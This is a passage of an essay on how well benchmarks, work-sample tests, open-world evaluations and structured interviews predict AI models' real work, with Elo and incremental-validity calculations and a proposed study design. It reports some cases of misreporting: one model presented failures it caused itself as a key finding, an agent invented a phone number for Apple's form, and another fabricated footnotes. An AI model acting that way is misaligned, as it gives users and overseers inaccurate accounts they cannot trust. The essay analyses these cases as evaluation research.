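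The graders also add noise. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of unsigned notes that appears to be about GDPval, reports that two human experts agreed on 71 per cent of comparisons, while an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 66 per cent. The five-point loss is small given how much time the automated grader saves. But the notes also report that it agreed less well with experts about work from capable OpenAI models, which is a problem for anyone choosing between OpenAI's models and a rival's.

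Much of what people read about GDPval comes from machine grading. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that results commonly appear as GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model does the grading. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that A beats B is:

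P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A model with a ten-point lead should win about 51.4 per cent of the time, so the top three are practically level. Opus 5.5 should beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose score Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600, about 82 per cent of the time.

Zhu also took GDPval scores from Artificial Analysis, as Elo ratings, so a language model graded the work. For GDPval, then, the finding that a model's other benchmark scores predict most of its score on work-like benchmarks is about predicting a language model's grades. It would be useful to know whether those other scores predict experts' grades equally well.

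### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the human experts on the GDPval benchmark. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho describes trying to get AI agents to do three tasks from his job as a researcher there. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its forecasts were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch, even after he had given it about forty comments. ChatGPT Atlas copied an article into a publishing tool but made up the footnotes.

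Ho chose tasks that he thought would be hard, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each and judged the results himself. He also did part of the testing with models other than the one that had matched the experts. So the test doesn't prove that GDPval is wrong, but it suggests one reason a high GDPval score may not carry over to a job. Benchmark tasks have to be tidy and self-contained, while Ho's involved awkward software, unwritten preferences and many small steps.

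Epoch AI later made the test more systematic, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each got 11 tasks across five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. The models had about the same background information as a new employee, with their own workspace and Google account. They got one attempt at each task and no human help.

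In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the work against the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 per cent of the criteria. In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The table shows the scores beside those from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The October index scores come from Mantell and Stewart, and the score of 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

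| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Work criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | roughly level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Someone choosing between the two November models by the index would have had no reason to prefer either, but they were 17 points apart at Epoch. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored several points higher on the index than its predecessor, yet it was no better at Epoch's work, assuming both rounds used the same tasks and standards.

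A gap of 17 points is large, but it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models typically varied by 25 points from one task to the next, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, a little less than half the gap. The difference is probably real, but it could easily be 5 points or 30. Each model also attempted each task only once, so the results don't show how much its work varies from run to run.

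A score of 65 or 82 per cent doesn't show that a model can do the job. None of the six November models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, although Hong found that two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn that the criteria the models met may be the easy ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. This work would meet several criteria, such as having a question, a method and some data, even though its conclusion was false.

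A model can lead a benchmark of office work on partial credit and still complete few of the tasks. In Artificial Analysis's results for June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the 91 tasks. Arithmetic alone would produce some gap like this. If a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 95 per cent of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only 36 per cent of the time.

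### Work samples that disagree

The November models ranked in the opposite order on a different set of work tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, even though it did badly at software engineering. The tasks are very hard, and the best model scored 12 per cent when *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark.

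So a work sample from one employer may be a poor guide to another employer's work. Epoch's tasks lean towards charts, research reports and judgment about what matters in a set of results, while GDPx leans towards specialised technical fields. This supports Mollick's advice that a company should use its own tasks. It also means that Epoch's result isn't evidence that work samples predict job performance in general. Epoch measured how well models did its own work and found that the index forecast this badly for two models, but nobody used the work scores to forecast anything else.

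Even the same kind of score can mean very different things. The Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, measures how often human judges consider a model's work at least as good as a professional's. Its projects are real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and web design. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total.

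The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. That works out at 38, 20 and 15 projects. Fable's lead is clear, but the five-project gap between the other two could be chance. When the benchmark launched, the top rate was 2.5 per cent. On GDPval, an older model had already reached about 74 per cent. The difference must come largely from the choice of tasks, since a project with 3D models or video requires skills that a spreadsheet doesn't.

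Work samples also need repeated runs. Mercor (2026), a company that supplies experts to AI developers, ran models four times on each task in its own benchmark of professional work. In some tasks, a model made sense of a messy set of messages in one run and didn't look for the necessary figures in another. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3 per cent of the tasks in all four runs, but other models of similar ability solved a larger share at least once. A company that needs the same invoice handled correctly every day should look at the share solved in all four runs, while the share solved at least once is more useful to a company that can pick the best of four drafts.

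### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues describe tests that are even less like benchmarks, which they call open-world evaluations. An agent gets one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting with live websites and services. People may step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks the agent, such as a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The evaluators then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a score. In one example the paper cites, Claude agents built a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for about $20,000. In another, Claude ran a small office shop with real customers and money.

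For their own test, Kapoor and colleagues told an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the publishing process, which involved certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, questionnaires and Apple's review. The agent took about 45 minutes to make a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit it. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

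People had to step in five times. In four cases, the cause was Apple's rules, the researchers' own requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. In the other, the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier, and it solved the problem after asking for help. A benchmark would probably have counted those four cases against the agent or removed the obstacles in advance, making the task less realistic.

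The record also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, although it had asked for help with the login details. A score would have missed this. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing, so approval was a coarse measure of quality. If an interviewer had asked beforehand what the agent would do when a form required information it didn't have, the agent might well have said that it would ask, which would have been true of the login details but not of the phone number. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged the agent to invent the number, because they had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it.

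Kapoor and colleagues did one run with one model, and they accept that such tests can't rank models, since two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. A single success is also weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because an agent with a 5 per cent success rate could still pass a single trial. The run does show that the task is possible, which is useful to Apple because it may soon have to deal with large numbers of apps from agents. Kapoor and colleagues told the company four weeks before they published.

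People can also disagree about what a success means. Enthusiasts saw the compiler as months of expert engineering done in days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would have written, and both descriptions fit the program. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state beforehand which capability they are testing and what a success would prove. They also ask evaluators to record every human intervention, publish their logs, do practice runs and report the costs.

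### What carries over from hiring

The correlations in the table of hiring methods, 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, can't simply be applied to models, because a correlation depends on the candidates as well as the test. If a researcher included models from 2023 along with today's, almost any sensible test would correlate strongly with the quality of their work. Among the leading models of one month, the same test might hardly correlate at all, for the same reason that typing speed does little to distinguish people hired for their typing. Epoch's two November models are an extreme case, since they had practically the same index score.

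An interview's reliability is much easier to measure with a model than with a person, and much easier to improve by averaging repeated results. An examiner can ask a model the same question twenty times in new conversations, and it won't remember the earlier ones unless somebody has given it a memory. People remember the questions, get tired and prepare better answers.

An employer can also test the same model that will do the job. Work samples for human applicants, with a validity of 0.33, have to be short because applicants won't work for a month without pay. A company could run six models on last month's emails in an afternoon and compare their replies with those its staff sent. This test is so close to the real job that there is less left to predict. It doesn't show what happens afterwards, such as whether the customer writes back angrily, and it is harder to arrange for a project that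 takes weeks.

However, copying a model also copies its mistakes. If 100 clerks each mishandle a different kind of refund, a customer who complains will probably reach one who gets it right, but if 100 copies of one model mishandle the same kind, the customer may never reach one that does. So a rare mistake matters more in a model than in a single employee, and an average score can hide it.

Research on models also has far fewer candidates to work with. Studies of hiring methods pool tens of thousands of people, while there may be a few dozen models worth comparing, and many are close relatives. A rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the damage. If a sample consists of families of m models, and the correlation between members of the same family is c, then:

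effective number of models = number of models / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Thirty models in six families of five, with c at 0.5, carry about as much information as ten unrelated ones. If an interview correlated 0.45 with the quality of the models' work, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.70 with 30 unrelated models, but from about −0.25 to 0.84 with ten. The wider interval includes zero, so a study of the 30 related models couldn't establish that the interview predicted the quality of their work at all.

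Models differ from applicants in two other ways. An applicant may have seen some interview questions on Glassdoor, but developers train models on huge numbers of test questions and often on tasks that closely resemble the benchmarks. Interviewers also learn what a good answer implies from experience with people, whereas a model can explain a rhyme scheme and then rhyme "soft" with "out".

Lessons about interview structure are more likely to apply to models, because they are mostly about the interviewer. Set questions, anchored scales, separate graders and a fixed formula for combining scores should make it harder to mistake style for substance, whether the answer comes from an applicant or a model. This is an argument from analogy and should be tested by interviewing the same models with and without these safeguards.

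### How much would an interview add?

Kim, Yu, Shi, Chen and their colleagues had models question other models, but didn't check the interview scores against work the models later did for people. The closest study Zhu cites, by Wan and colleagues (2026), covers only benchmarks. They wrote benchmarks for particular occupations and tested, across ten models, whether these predicted GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did. In most comparisons, the occupational benchmarks predicted them as well or better. This is mildly encouraging for tests based on the content of a job, but ten models is a very small sample.

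A company that considers interviewing models already has their benchmark scores, which cost it nothing. What it needs to know is the interview's incremental validity, which depends on three correlations:

- r1, between the benchmark and real work
- r2, between the interview and real work
- r12, between the benchmark and the interview

The share of the variance in work quality that the two tests explain together is:

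R² = (r1² + r2² − 2·r1·r2·r12) / (1 − r12²)

With invented values of 0.50 for r1 and 0.45 for r2, the benchmark alone explains 0.50², or 0.25, of the variance. If the interview and the benchmark correlate at 0.60, the numerator is 0.25 + 0.2025 − 0.27, or 0.1825, and the denominator is 0.64.

| r12 | R², benchmark alone | R², both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
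| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The same interview, with the same validity of 0.45, can thus be a valuable addition or a waste of time. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged to give the gain directly:

gain = (r2 − r1·r12)² / (1 − r12²)

If the interview picked up only what the benchmark already measures, its correlation with work would be r1·r12. When r12 is 0.90, that product is 0.45, which is the interview's entire correlation with work.

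The formula also shows that an interview can agree only weakly with a benchmark, as LivingArena does with MMLU-Pro, and still add nothing to the prediction. If r12 is 0.20 but the interview correlates only 0.10 with real work, the gain is again zero.

### The missing study

A study of 30 models could easily find a gain that isn't there. Any extra predictor, even a column of random numbers, raises R² in the sample used to fit the formula. With 30 models and a benchmark that explains 0.25, random numbers would raise it by about 0.027 on average. The real gain in the middle row of the table is only 0.035. The study therefore has to test its forecasts on models that played no part in fitting them. It could work as follows:

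1. An organisation supplies 20 tasks that it really needs done and has never published. Every model does each task at least three times, with the same tools and budget.
2. Two experts grade each result separately. They don't know which model produced it or how the models did on any other test, and they also grade some work by the organisation's own staff without knowing it.
3. Before the grading starts, the researchers record each model's average on a fixed list of benchmarks.
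4. Interviewers who haven't seen those averages question every model in several fresh conversations. They use the same opening questions and the same scoring guide, and ask a set number of follow-ups. Other people score the transcripts.
5. Each model also answers the opening questions in writing, followed by fixed extra questions instead of tailored ones. Separately, it does a short work sample that costs about as much as the interview.
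6. The researchers fit the forecasting formula on all the model families except one, forecast the work of the family they left out, and repeat this for each family in turn.

The fifth step checks whether the interview itself improves the prediction. If the interview predicts the model's work better than the benchmarks but no better than the fixed written questions, the benefit came from free-form answers or from questions about the job, and the company doesn't need an interviewer. If the work sample predicts better than both, Mollick's advice is right and the word "interview" is misleading.

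The interviews and the finished work need to be scored by different judges. If one LLM judge scored both, its bias toward long answers could create a false correlation between the two sets of scores, as likeability may do in hiring when it raises both interview scores and later performance ratings. Outcomes that need no judge, such as whether a program runs or whether a customer had to write again, would be better still.

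Leaving out whole families matters because the formula could otherwise reflect how one developer's models tend to behave. For example, a formula fitted partly on Claude Opus 5.5 would have an unfair advantage in forecasting Claude Fable 5.2's performance. An even stricter test would settle the formula first and then apply it to models released later, which is what a company has to do when it chooses a new model.

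The main obstacle is the expert time required. If an expert needs an hour per result, as in GDPval, then 30 models, 20 tasks, three runs and two graders take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's working time. Even then, the study could detect only a large benefit. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain of 0.13 from the table, researchers would need about 40 unrelated models. For the gain of 0.035, they would need about 160, which is more than the available model families could plausibly provide.

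Researchers could learn more from the same models by predicting where each one will fail as well as how good it is overall. An interviewer who found that a model confuses refunds with exchanges would predict trouble with one kind of email and not with the others. With 30 models and 20 tasks, there are 600 such predictions to check. They aren't independent, but they test whether interviews can find specific misunderstandings, as Erlwanger's questions did with Benny, whose overall score was fine.
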